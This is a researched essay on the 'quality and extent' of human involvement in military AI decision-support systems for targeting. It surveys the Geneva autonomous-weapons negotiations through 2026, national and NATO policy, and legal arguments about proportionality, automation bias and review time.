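# Human involvement in military decision-support systems: what its "quality and extent" mean and how they could be assessed

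## Decision-support systems and the people who use them

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data or proposes actions for a person, who must then decide what to do with the output. Armed forces use such software for maintenance, supply and wargaming as well as for attacks. Most of the concern is about targeting, the process of choosing people and objects and applying force against them. Targeting software may sort drone footage, mark a building as a likely weapons store or rank a list of possible strikes.

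Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that armed forces have used computerised decision aids for decades. Many of these follow fixed rules. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for example, gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone who knows the formula can check it. Newer systems rely on machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often struggle to trace how an input led to an output. These AI-based systems are what raised the question of how much, and how well, people are still involved.

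### Describing, predicting and recommending

Researchers usually sort these systems by their output. A descriptive system organises what sensors and reports have already recorded, for example by finding vehicles in satellite images or putting friendly and enemy units on a map. A predictive system estimates something nobody has observed, such as where enemy troops will move next, or how senior a man is in an armed group, judging by his contacts. A recommending system proposes an action. It may suggest a route, match a weapon to a target, or make a nomination, which means putting forward a person, object or place as a possible target. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, stress that these functions do not build on one another, so a system may perform one of them or all three.

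The difference affects how easily a user can catch a mistake. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a 2023 panel on which Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said that when software detects objects in satellite images, the result passes through people who can notice errors. When software selects actions, he said, there is much less of a human buffer. Someone looking at a photograph can see that the software has labelled a school bus as a military lorry. To reject a recommended strike, the same person would have to reconstruct the data behind it, its aim and the alternatives that the software ranked lower.

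*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a sample of mostly American systems and sorted their tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. It found that vendors such as Palantir, Scale AI and Anduril promote awareness tools that also support planning or predict outcomes. Anyone assessing human involvement therefore has to classify the particular output a user receives rather than rely on the product's name.

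A description can also influence a decision without recommending anything. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system that ranks potential targets and so influences which ones its user looks at. The user can reject a bad entry at the top of the list but is not prompted to question what the software left out. For a similar reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens the human role, although it appears to weaken that role in some cases.

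### How autonomous weapons differ

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its user makes a general decision in advance, such as on the type of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever its sensors detect. With decision support, a person decides about the particular target. Blanchard and Bruun add that autonomous weapons operate only in the attack phase of targeting, while decision support can contribute before, during and after that phase.

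An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. This safeguard is only as strong as the person's real ability to disbelieve the output. Many people find it reassuring, and the Asser Institute's *The need for speed* gives this as part of the reason decision support has received less attention than autonomous weapons. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, whose argument the institute summarises there, dispute the reassurance.

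The boundary between the two is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which kind of system a piece of equipment is at a given time. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law who spoke on the same panel as Pavlin, instead asks whether the software has the capacity to connect its data processing to the physical means of using force, whether or not a person stands in between. By that test, a Patriot battery is a decision-making system in both modes. Her test suits a lawyer deciding which equipment to review, but the mode matters more for judging what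 the crew contributes, because switching modes changes the crew's job.

### One nomination through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence from setting aims through finding, checking and approving targets to attack and review. Blanchard and Bruun condense published military doctrine into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. They add that in practice the phases overlap and work moves back and forth between them. Armed forces differ in how they divide the work, and in a small headquarters one person may hold two roles. A hypothetical case of a warehouse on the edge of a town shows a typical division.

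The commander authorises attacks and answers for them. She first sets an aim, to stop rocket fire from the district, and limits on how her forces may pursue it. Software plays little part at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for setting aims at this level as more an aspiration than a reality.

In the second phase, a system compares satellite images with phone-location data and flags the warehouse because lorries arrive there at night and some of the phones inside have also been near launch sites. The operator, who works with the system and checks its output, receives a marked image and a score. He should find out how old the image is and whether a civilian business such as a grocer might also receive deliveries at night.

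The operator's check is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what the machine has not flagged. He may accept the flag on the warehouse because the score is high, or overlook a clinic next door because the software did not mark it.

If the operator accepts the flag, an intelligence analyst takes over the nomination. She looks for other sources, such as an intercepted call or an informant's report, and assembles a file. (In other cases an analyst starts the nomination and uses the software only to add to it.) Her work protects against error only if her sources are independent of the one that produced the flag. If the informant's report was already in the system's data, she will think two sources agree when there is really only one. Pavlin raised a related worry on the panel about how an error in one AI component might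 cascade through a system, and whether the user can catch it.

A military lawyer then advises on whether the attack would be lawful. An entry on a target list does not settle this. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, defines a target broadly enough to include areas and groups of people that forces intend only to influence by non-lethal means, and the United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. The lawyer applies international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most:

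- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects, and a civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules.

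Lawyers disagree about what these rules require of the person reviewing a machine's output. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, another of the panellists, pointed out that detecting the shape of a tank does not establish whether attacking it at that moment is lawful. The software supplies a technical proxy, and a person still has to make the legal judgement.

The file returns to the commander, who approves the attack, rejects it or sends the file back with questions. She reads a summary of the file, which an analyst built from a flag that an operator accepted. If she approves, the third phase begins, and an operator watches the site on live video, perhaps with software that tracks movement. The duty to take precautions still applies, and the commander can call off the attack if children appear in the yard.

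In the fourth phase, an analyst judges the damage, often by comparing images from before and after the strike. If she wrongly records that the site held a weapons store, that record can become part of the data used to nominate the next target.

In this example, people do most of their work before the commander reads anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. An inquiry into the approval alone would miss the steps at which people had the best chance of finding the mistake. When a target appears suddenly during a mission, people may have only minutes to complete the same steps, and fewer of them may share the work.

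### The origin of "quality and extent"

The phrase "quality and extent" comes from diplomacy about autonomous weapons. States discuss these weapons in Geneva, in a group of governmental experts set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, states agreed on ten guiding principles there in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. The treaty's members endorsed all eleven at their November 2019 meeting, and the text is in Annex III of the meeting's *Final report* (United Nations, 2019), document CCW/MSP/2019/9.

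Principle (c) was the late addition. States said in its first sentence that human-machine interaction, which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, should ensure that the use of such weapons complies with international law. They said in the second that those determining "the quality and extent of human-machine interaction" should consider a range of factors, and they listed two, "the operational context" and "the characteristics and capabilities of the weapons system as a whole".

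The states defined neither "quality" nor "extent". The word "including" before the two factors leaves the list open, and both factors concern the weapon and its surroundings. The list does not mention the user's training, workload or available information, though "operational context" could be read broadly enough to include some of these. How broadly to read it is unsettled. *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), published by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons, notes that the phrase could refer to one specific operation or to something as loose as use at sea. Richard Moyes, who wrote the commentary, called the principle a useful addition, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work. States had affirmed all eleven principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and diplomats have since drafted other wording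 for the human role.

Principle (c) concerns weapons, and a decision-support system is not a weapon. The panel that Woodcock recorded applied the principle's phrase "quality and extent" to decision support. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, organised the panel on 15 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The organisers asked how to ensure an adequate "quality and extent" of human-machine interaction for decision support, in particular so that its use complies with international law. Woodcock's report quotes principle (c) with ellipses where the original refers to weapons, so the quotation reads as a rule about systems in general. This extension is reasonable, but states had not agreed to it in 2019.

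The panel did not define "quality" or "extent" either, but its members named conditions for good interaction. Davison asked whether users have time to deliberate, whether they have the information needed for the judgements the law requires, and whether they know the system's limits well enough to challenge it. He warned of a human "rubber stamp". Klonowska said that whether users have one, three or five hours to decide would significantly change the interaction. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO wanted explanations brief enough for a user to take in, and metrics for testing concerns such as explainability.

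### Two words, two questions

The law does not define the "quality" or "extent" of human involvement. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, described the type and degree of human-machine interaction needed for legal compliance as a central issue in the dispute over autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) drew a useful distinction in their work on meaningful human control, the much-contested demand that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force. They separated the quality of human involvement, which they tied to training and design, from the exclusive control privileges that operators should hold, and considered the privileges the more important problem. That priority is doubtful for decision support, because the person already has the privilege of deciding and the open question is what they can do with it.

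A similar division gives "extent" and "quality" workable, though unofficial, meanings. The extent of involvement is how much people do, at which steps and with what authority. Its quality is whether those people have the knowledge, time and freedom to find errors and improve the decision. The definition includes freedom because an expert with plenty of time is still of little use if her superiors expect her to approve everything.

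A person can have a large formal role in a decision while the quality of their involvement is low. Suppose a reviewer receives a hundred nominations in a shift, ten of them are wrong, and no strike can go ahead without her approval. She approves each one after ten seconds. Her formal role at this step is about as large as it could be, but she has spent less than seventeen minutes on a hundred strikes, and all ten errors have gone through, as they would have without any review. Nadibaidze and colleagues make the general point that having a human "in the loop", meaning one whose action the process requires, does not guarantee high-quality involvement.

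Human involvement can also be high in quality but too limited in extent. A second reviewer examines only twenty of the hundred, but she has half an hour for each, access to the original images and the authority to stop a strike. If the ten errors are spread evenly, about two will be among her twenty, and she may well find both, but the other eight will pass unreviewed.

Ten seconds may be enough to confirm a tank standing alone in a desert, but it is far too short to examine why software has linked a man to an armed group through his telephone contacts. A record of unbroken approval does not prove that a reviewer was careless, because a diligent reviewer would also have approved all hundred nominations if they were all correct. The difference between a diligent reviewer and a careless one lies in how each responds when the software is wrong.

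## What governments have agreed about human involvement

Governments have agreed in some detail on the human role in using autonomous weapons, but only in general terms on the human role in decision support. The detailed texts come from the group of governmental experts in Geneva, whose mandate covers only weapons. The texts that cover targeting software come from summits, the General Assembly, defence ministries and NATO. They contain very little that outsiders could check for compliance.

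### The Geneva draft of December 2025

From 2024 the Geneva group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains wording on which the group had provisionally found consensus. (The initials stand for the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Its main provision on people is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of such weapons comply with international law. The states did not define the phrase. They listed measures instead, and several of these describe what people should do or what they need in order to do it:

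- A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular as they concern the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions.
- Those responsible for the weapon limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
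- Commanders and operators receive guidance and training on what the weapon can and cannot do.
- The interface between person and machine is understandable.
- States take steps to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".

The first three measures mostly concern the extent of involvement, and the other three its quality. The draft described the user's side much more fully than guiding principle (c) does.

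An inspector with access to military orders could check some of this. If an order lets a weapon attack radar vehicles in one valley for two hours, and no more than four times, the inspector can compare the order with the weapon's log. The measure on automation bias is much harder to check. The states named no test and no acceptable rate of error, so a government could claim compliance after giving its operators a single lecture. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that a few participants in a January 2026 consultation objected that the draft only recommends legal reviews, testing and training, when it should require them. The draft also leaves the checking to each state, through internal investigations and a voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews.

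The draft does not cover decision support. The states characterised an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. In the warehouse case, software identifies the building but a commander selects it, so the draft would not apply. Acheson reports a dispute over the word "identify", which the chair had put back into the text. Critics feared that the word would narrow which weapons the draft covers, since a weapon would then have to perform all three tasks. Either way, the draft would not cover a program that only identifies targets.

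The measures would transfer fairly easily to decision-support systems. Training, a readable interface and protection against automation bias are as useful to an analyst reviewing a list of nominated targets as to the crew of an autonomous weapon.

### The elements adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that the last session could continue. UNODA (2026) lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

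In den Bosch summarised the adopted elements the following week at a meeting to prepare the treaty's Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the meeting in an automatic transcript. He said the elements characterise autonomous weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, and require control and human judgement, specifying how people exercise both. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability. The Italian delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". This wording seems to allow a commander to set limits in advance and not watch the attack.

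The December draft had described the human element in one compound phrase, but the wording had apparently changed, and the chair and the American delegate now spoke of "control and human judgment" as two concepts. The United States had objected to the compound phrase in an earlier round. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, its delegates said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, and that treating it as a single standard would invite more divergent readings. After the adoption, they praised the group for explaining how the two concepts relate. In the new wording, "human" qualifies only "judgment", which may matter to lawyers who later ask whether a machine can exercise the control.

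On the final day, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair also explained how the group understood its characterisation of an autonomous weapon. He said it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so a Patriot battery might count even when its crew uses the manual mode. He distinguished planners who pick out a particular formation, and so determine a specific group of targets themselves, from planners who name only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and leave the system to decide which ones to engage. In the second case, the weapon remains within the characterisation.

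A commander who approves a strike on one warehouse has made the first kind of choice, even if she relied entirely on software to find it. The characterisation depends on who determined the target, not on how well they did it.

### What the negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, called the report "significantly watered down" and blamed states including Russia and the United States. It said the report had lost references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that its scope had narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law. Other records support most of this account, though some details need correcting.

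The December draft included a provision on due regard for ethical considerations, but the adopted report did not. At the preparatory meeting, the Panamanian delegate named ethical considerations among the report's gaps, along with practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. The Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

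Whether the final report lost language on predictability and reliability depends on which draft it is compared with. The December draft did not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and some participants in the January consultation complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. At least some of it evidently came back during 2026, because the Armenian delegate welcomed safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, says that the American and Russian delegations then removed the words "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch is thus right about the last round of bargaining, but the final report lost nothing on this point compared with the December draft.

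Its claim about scope needs qualifying, because the chair described the requirement of control and human judgement as serving compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Many lawyers would include some human rights law in that phrase, so the provision may be narrower than in December but still wider than humanitarian law alone.

Not all the deletions were made on the final night. Under one paragraph in the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair removed the corresponding paragraph himself. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript for 3 September, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion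 but carried on. Other provisions seem to have failed for lack of agreement. The French delegate later said that legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's power to change its mission parameters were missing and needed further work. The American delegate also described the review of modifications as unfinished.

According to IANS, negotiators also removed a provision that would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This is the most relevant deletion for decision support, but Human Rights Watch does not mention it. The Post's account is hard to confirm because it relies on documents and on three people familiar with talks held with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The nearest provision in the December draft is the human assessment of legal obligations. A duty to review every target would have been odd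 in a text about weapons that engage targets without an operator's intervention, since it would have made them close to decision-support systems. The deleted provision may have required a more general assessment. Either way, it would have been the closest the Geneva texts came to a rule about people checking targets nominated by a machine.

Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that the group works by consensus and drops much-discussed provisions when states cannot agree on them. The adopted elements therefore show what even the most reluctant states would accept in a non-binding text, and the absence of a provision does not show that most governments reject it.

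### The dispute over a binding rule

By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. The Austrian delegate argued that states need legal clarity, and that differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine the application of international law. In Austria's view, more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the issues the group had failed to settle. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations warned that talks would stall while research and deployment went ahead.

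The International Committee of the Red Cross wants more than general wording on control. In its working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. These rules would be simpler to check than a standard of judgement, because an inspector could start from the target types a weapon accepts.

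Russia considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that the technology could reduce harm in war. He accepted that human control is important for compliance but held that each state should decide the forms and methods of that control, which would leave others without a standard to apply.

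Turkey joined the consensus only after recording a long reservation. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies many of the rules on attacks, and that each state is bound only by its own obligations.

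The United States prefers to spell out what existing law requires and which measures help forces comply with it. It has suggested expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India, which also wants deliberations to continue, worries that rules could stigmatise the technology and impede legitimate research.

The objection to a single phrase has some merit. "Context-appropriate" control does not specify how long an analyst should spend on a file, and two governments could endorse the phrase while training their staff in opposite ways. Concrete measures would help more, but if the Post's account is right, the United States also helped to delete concrete requirements, such as that weapons operate predictably and reliably. Turkey's reservation supports Austria's worry, because states that appeal to existing law do not all have the same law in mind.

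### The mandate of November 2026

At their Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. A News reports that the group is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The conference chose the verb "develop" for the mandate as a compromise after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, says Russia led the opposition, while the United States was hesitant about a binding protocol but willing to look for a consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant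 achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

The mandate changes little for decision-support systems because it concerns autonomous weapons. Even a binding protocol in 2028 would not cover a system that nominates targets for a person to approve, unless states widened its scope.

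### Agreements on military AI in general

Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have produced documents that cover decision support. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, governments endorsed a *Call to Action*. They acknowledged that AI can shape decisions, committed to keeping humans responsible and accountable for those decisions, and called for human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacities. The call for oversight concerns the quality of involvement, but the governments did not say how much time would be enough.

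The *Blueprint for Action*, from the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It also covers people's ability to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. The United States endorsed it and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, a smaller group of states supported *Pathways to Action*, which covers human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China joined. None of the three documents is binding or sets a threshold for adequate human involvement.

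In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, a scope that easily includes decision support. The first informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says they could be the start of a permanent forum, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. So far the process has given states a place to discuss the human role in decision support but has not produced rules for it.

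The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a separate American initiative from 2023, was more precise about the user. The United States and the states that joined it held that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Including those who approve its use is helpful because it extends the training from operators to commanders. An assessor could ask for the training records, though the declaration has no mechanism for this.

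### American, British and NATO policy

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It applies to the design, development, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems (text annotated in Scharre, 2023), so it does not cover stand-alone decision-support software. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include some guided missiles, engage only targets that a human operator has selected (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If such a missile hits a warehouse, the directive governs the missile but not the separate program that proposed the warehouse as a target. A targeting aid built into a weapon, such as one that points out possible targets to a gunner, can come under the directive as part of that weapon.

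The directive's distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support software follows from its purpose. The United States told the UN in 2024 that its definitions depend on the function a machine performs, not on how sophisticated it is. Phalanx, a ship's gun that has shot at incoming missiles for decades, is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, while a far more advanced program that ranks a thousand buildings is not a weapon. This distinction makes sense if the main concern is a machine that fires by itself, but it leaves out cases in which a person fires because of what a machine has shown them.

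President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but according to IANS the revised version had not appeared by late September. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to strike, deals more directly with decision support. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine includes a new chapter on the future, which contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of war may require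 completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the chapter concerns the future and the official described the present. Monitoring is still a smaller role than initiating, because a person who monitors an action needs a reason only to interrupt it, not to start it. The Pentagon does not publish the current doctrine, so outsiders cannot see how it divides these roles.

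British policy covers decision support directly. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* applies to AI across defence and includes principles on human responsibility and on understanding how systems work. It rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not require real-time supervision in every case. A 2024 directive, *JSP 936*, turns the principles into procedures under which defence bodies appoint senior officers for responsible AI and project teams assess ethical risks. An auditor could use these assessments to see what a team expected of the human reviewer before the system entered service, but would still need evidence of what reviewers do under pressure.

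NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, also covers more than weapons. Its six principles include explainability and traceability, reliability, and governability, which calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to switch a system off. The United States accepted explainability and reliability in this strategy, so its resistance in Geneva may have had less to do with the properties themselves than with including them in a text that could become a treaty, which other governments could hold it to.

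## Legal and philosophical arguments about human judgement

Government texts on military AI often refer to human judgement but seldom explain why an attack needs it. Lawyers argue that the law of armed conflict binds people, that its rules call for judgements about a particular attack, and that a computer's output is only a technical proxy for such a judgement. They conclude that someone involved in the attack must have the information and time to judge. The argument is broadly sound, but each step supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw from it.

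### People bound by the rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies this argument to decision support in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a response to the General Assembly's request for views on military AI. The ICRC argues that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use a system, not on the system itself. This fits Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An analyst who prepares a strike can therefore share that duty with the commander who approves it.

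Placing a duty on a person leaves open how they may carry it out. Drivers, for example, must obey the speed limit but may use cruise control to do so. The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued in 2020 that states do not agree on whether the law requires a human decision in selecting and engaging targets. The ICRC takes the stricter view that individuals must make the legal determinations themselves.

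This disagreement is sharpest for autonomous weapons. With decision support, a person still makes the decision, and both sides accept that she is responsible for it. The first step therefore means that a commander cannot pass that responsibility to the software, but it does not yet show how much thinking she has to do.

### Judgements about a particular attack

The law of armed conflict contains both rules that a machine can apply and open-ended standards such as proportionality, the ban on attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Traffic law also contains both. A machine can apply a speed limit because it needs only a number and a speedometer, but nobody can write down in advance everything that the duty to drive with due care will require on a wet road beside a school.

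Klonowska, the international lawyer on the 2023 panel, said that this openness was deliberate. Woodcock reports her as saying that the drafters debated whether to set strict rules or give commanders discretion within reasonable limits, and chose discretion so that the law would still work when circumstances changed.

Some attacks, though, require little judgement. A warship far from any civilian vessel is a military objective, and there may be no civilian harm to weigh against sinking it. The second step matters most when a target's status depends on its present use or when civilians are nearby, and both are true of the warehouse on the edge of town.

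### One proportionality decision

Suppose analysts have confirmed that a warehouse next to a clinic contains rockets. Software estimates that a strike with a large bomb would kill fifteen civilians by day and four at night. The commander has to decide whether she may attack.

*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) stresses that attackers must exhaust the duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. A commander who expects an attack on rockets to cause four deaths should ask whether a smaller bomb, a warning or a delay would reduce the harm before asking whether four deaths are acceptable. If a smaller bomb would destroy the rockets and reduce the estimate to one death, she must weigh that one death, and she has no lawful reason to accept the other three.

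Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit of measurement. The military advantage also changes with circumstances. Destroying the rockets is worth much more if their crews plan to fire on a town tonight than if the commander expects a ceasefire by morning. The strike may be lawful in only one of these cases, even though the building and the casualty estimate are the same in both. The software may have no information about the expected ceasefire.

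Courts judge such decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. The test depends on what the commander knew or could have learned before the strike, not on the strike's results. Suppose the estimate of four deaths came from week-old phone data, while a report in the same file mentioned forty displaced people sleeping in the clinic. A commander who relied on the estimate and ignored the report would probably fail the test, even if everyone in the clinic survived. If nobody could have known about the forty people, their deaths would not by themselves prove that she broke the law.

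Reasonable commanders can disagree, so the standard allows a range of answers. It also depends on the experience and training officers share. An assessor therefore cannot mark most proportionality decisions as simply right or wrong, but can more easily check whether the commander looked for the facts any reasonable officer would have wanted, such as who was in the clinic that night.

The software could go further and label the strike "proportionate, 82 per cent". A machine-learning system would produce that figure by comparing the strike with past cases that people had labelled. If earlier commanders were careless about civilians, the score would reproduce their carelessness. It would also leave out any reason absent from the data, such as the expected ceasefire.

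The score could be a useful check on outliers, because a commander who is about to approve a strike that most of her predecessors would have refused has good reason to reconsider. This justifies using an unfavourable score to prompt a second look, but it doesn't justify approving a strike without examining it just because the score is favourable.

### Proxies and their limits

The proportionality score is an extreme case of what Davison, the ICRC adviser on the 2023 panel, called a technical proxy. Simpler outputs have the same limitation. Davison noted that some forces already follow the troubling practice of targeting men because they are of a certain age and carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for an attack. Developers who train software on such strikes, he said, have in effect encoded an unlawful practice. The software could then match the pattern perfectly and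 still select people whom it is unlawful to attack.

One difficulty with this step is that relying on proxies does not distinguish machines from people, because people rely on them too. A soldier who sees a man with a long object on his shoulder cannot observe that the man is taking a direct part in hostilities and has to infer it. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC accepts the result as one source of information for the commander.

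The more important difference is that a human analyst can notice when a proxy no longer fits. An analyst who knows the district may recognise an armed man as a policeman guarding a bank. Developers can program exceptions for police, but only for situations they foresaw, and an analyst may recognise one they missed. The analyst loses this advantage if they see only a score and a cropped photograph.

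If software confuses civilians with fighters less often than tired soldiers do, replacing some human judgements could save lives. Klonowska asked what a system's accuracy should be compared with, and whether the right comparison is a human with a gun. The proxy argument does not settle this question, because it establishes only that an output is evidence from which somebody must still draw the legal conclusion, and that evidence may be very good.

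### Time, information and a possible speed limit

The last step concerns the conditions under which a person can draw that conclusion. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), the ICRC says that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess information from all available sources. It wants users to have enough time to deliberate and to be able to understand the output, challenge it, check it against another source and disregard it.

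Armed forces want these systems largely because they save time. Arthur Holland Michel, in the study accompanying the ICRC's observations, reports estimates that target search and analysis could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes. Davison asked whether humanitarian law itself sets a speed limit, since it requires human judgement.

Supporters of the technology reply that better information can improve compliance, and the ICRC partly agrees. It suggests tools that track civilians and warn forces of their presence, recognise protective emblems, or help planners choose a weapon that causes less incidental harm. If the commander has a reliable tool that would show the forty people in the clinic, refusing to use it might fall short of the duty to take feasible precautions.

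Faster analysis can leave more time for judgement. If software cuts the search for rocket stores from five hours to one, the commander could spend the other four finding out about the clinic, or her headquarters could use them to find more targets. The outcome depends on orders and staffing, so one can infer little from the software's speed about whether civilians are safer.

The law sets no minimum time for a decision, but it limits speed indirectly because the required precautions take time. How much time depends on the situation. A commander whose unit is under fire may have only seconds, and need take only the precautions that are feasible in that time. A planned strike on a warehouse is not under the same pressure. If the only reason to hurry is that headquarters wants more strikes per day, it is hard to argue that another half-hour of checking was infeasible. The ICRC also points to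 American army guidance that recommends "tactical patience", or slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

Any such limit would apply to the number of approvals per reviewer, not the speed of the computer. If four reviewers each work ten hours and a proper check takes half an hour, they can check eighty files between them. If the software nominates four hundred, the reviewers must either cut each check to six minutes or leave 320 files waiting. Leaving them is lawful but wastes much of the software's output, so commanders will feel pressure to shorten the checks.

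In its 2025 submission, the ICRC makes preliminary recommendations on these conditions. It says developers should design interfaces that do not overwhelm users, and should test systems for automation bias and with realistic civilian behaviour. They should test again if a system changes or performs badly in war, and should tell users about the limits of the testing. Armed forces should ask whether to use a system at all before deciding how to use it. The ICRC rules out any role for these systems in nuclear command and control, and any use that feeds targets directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

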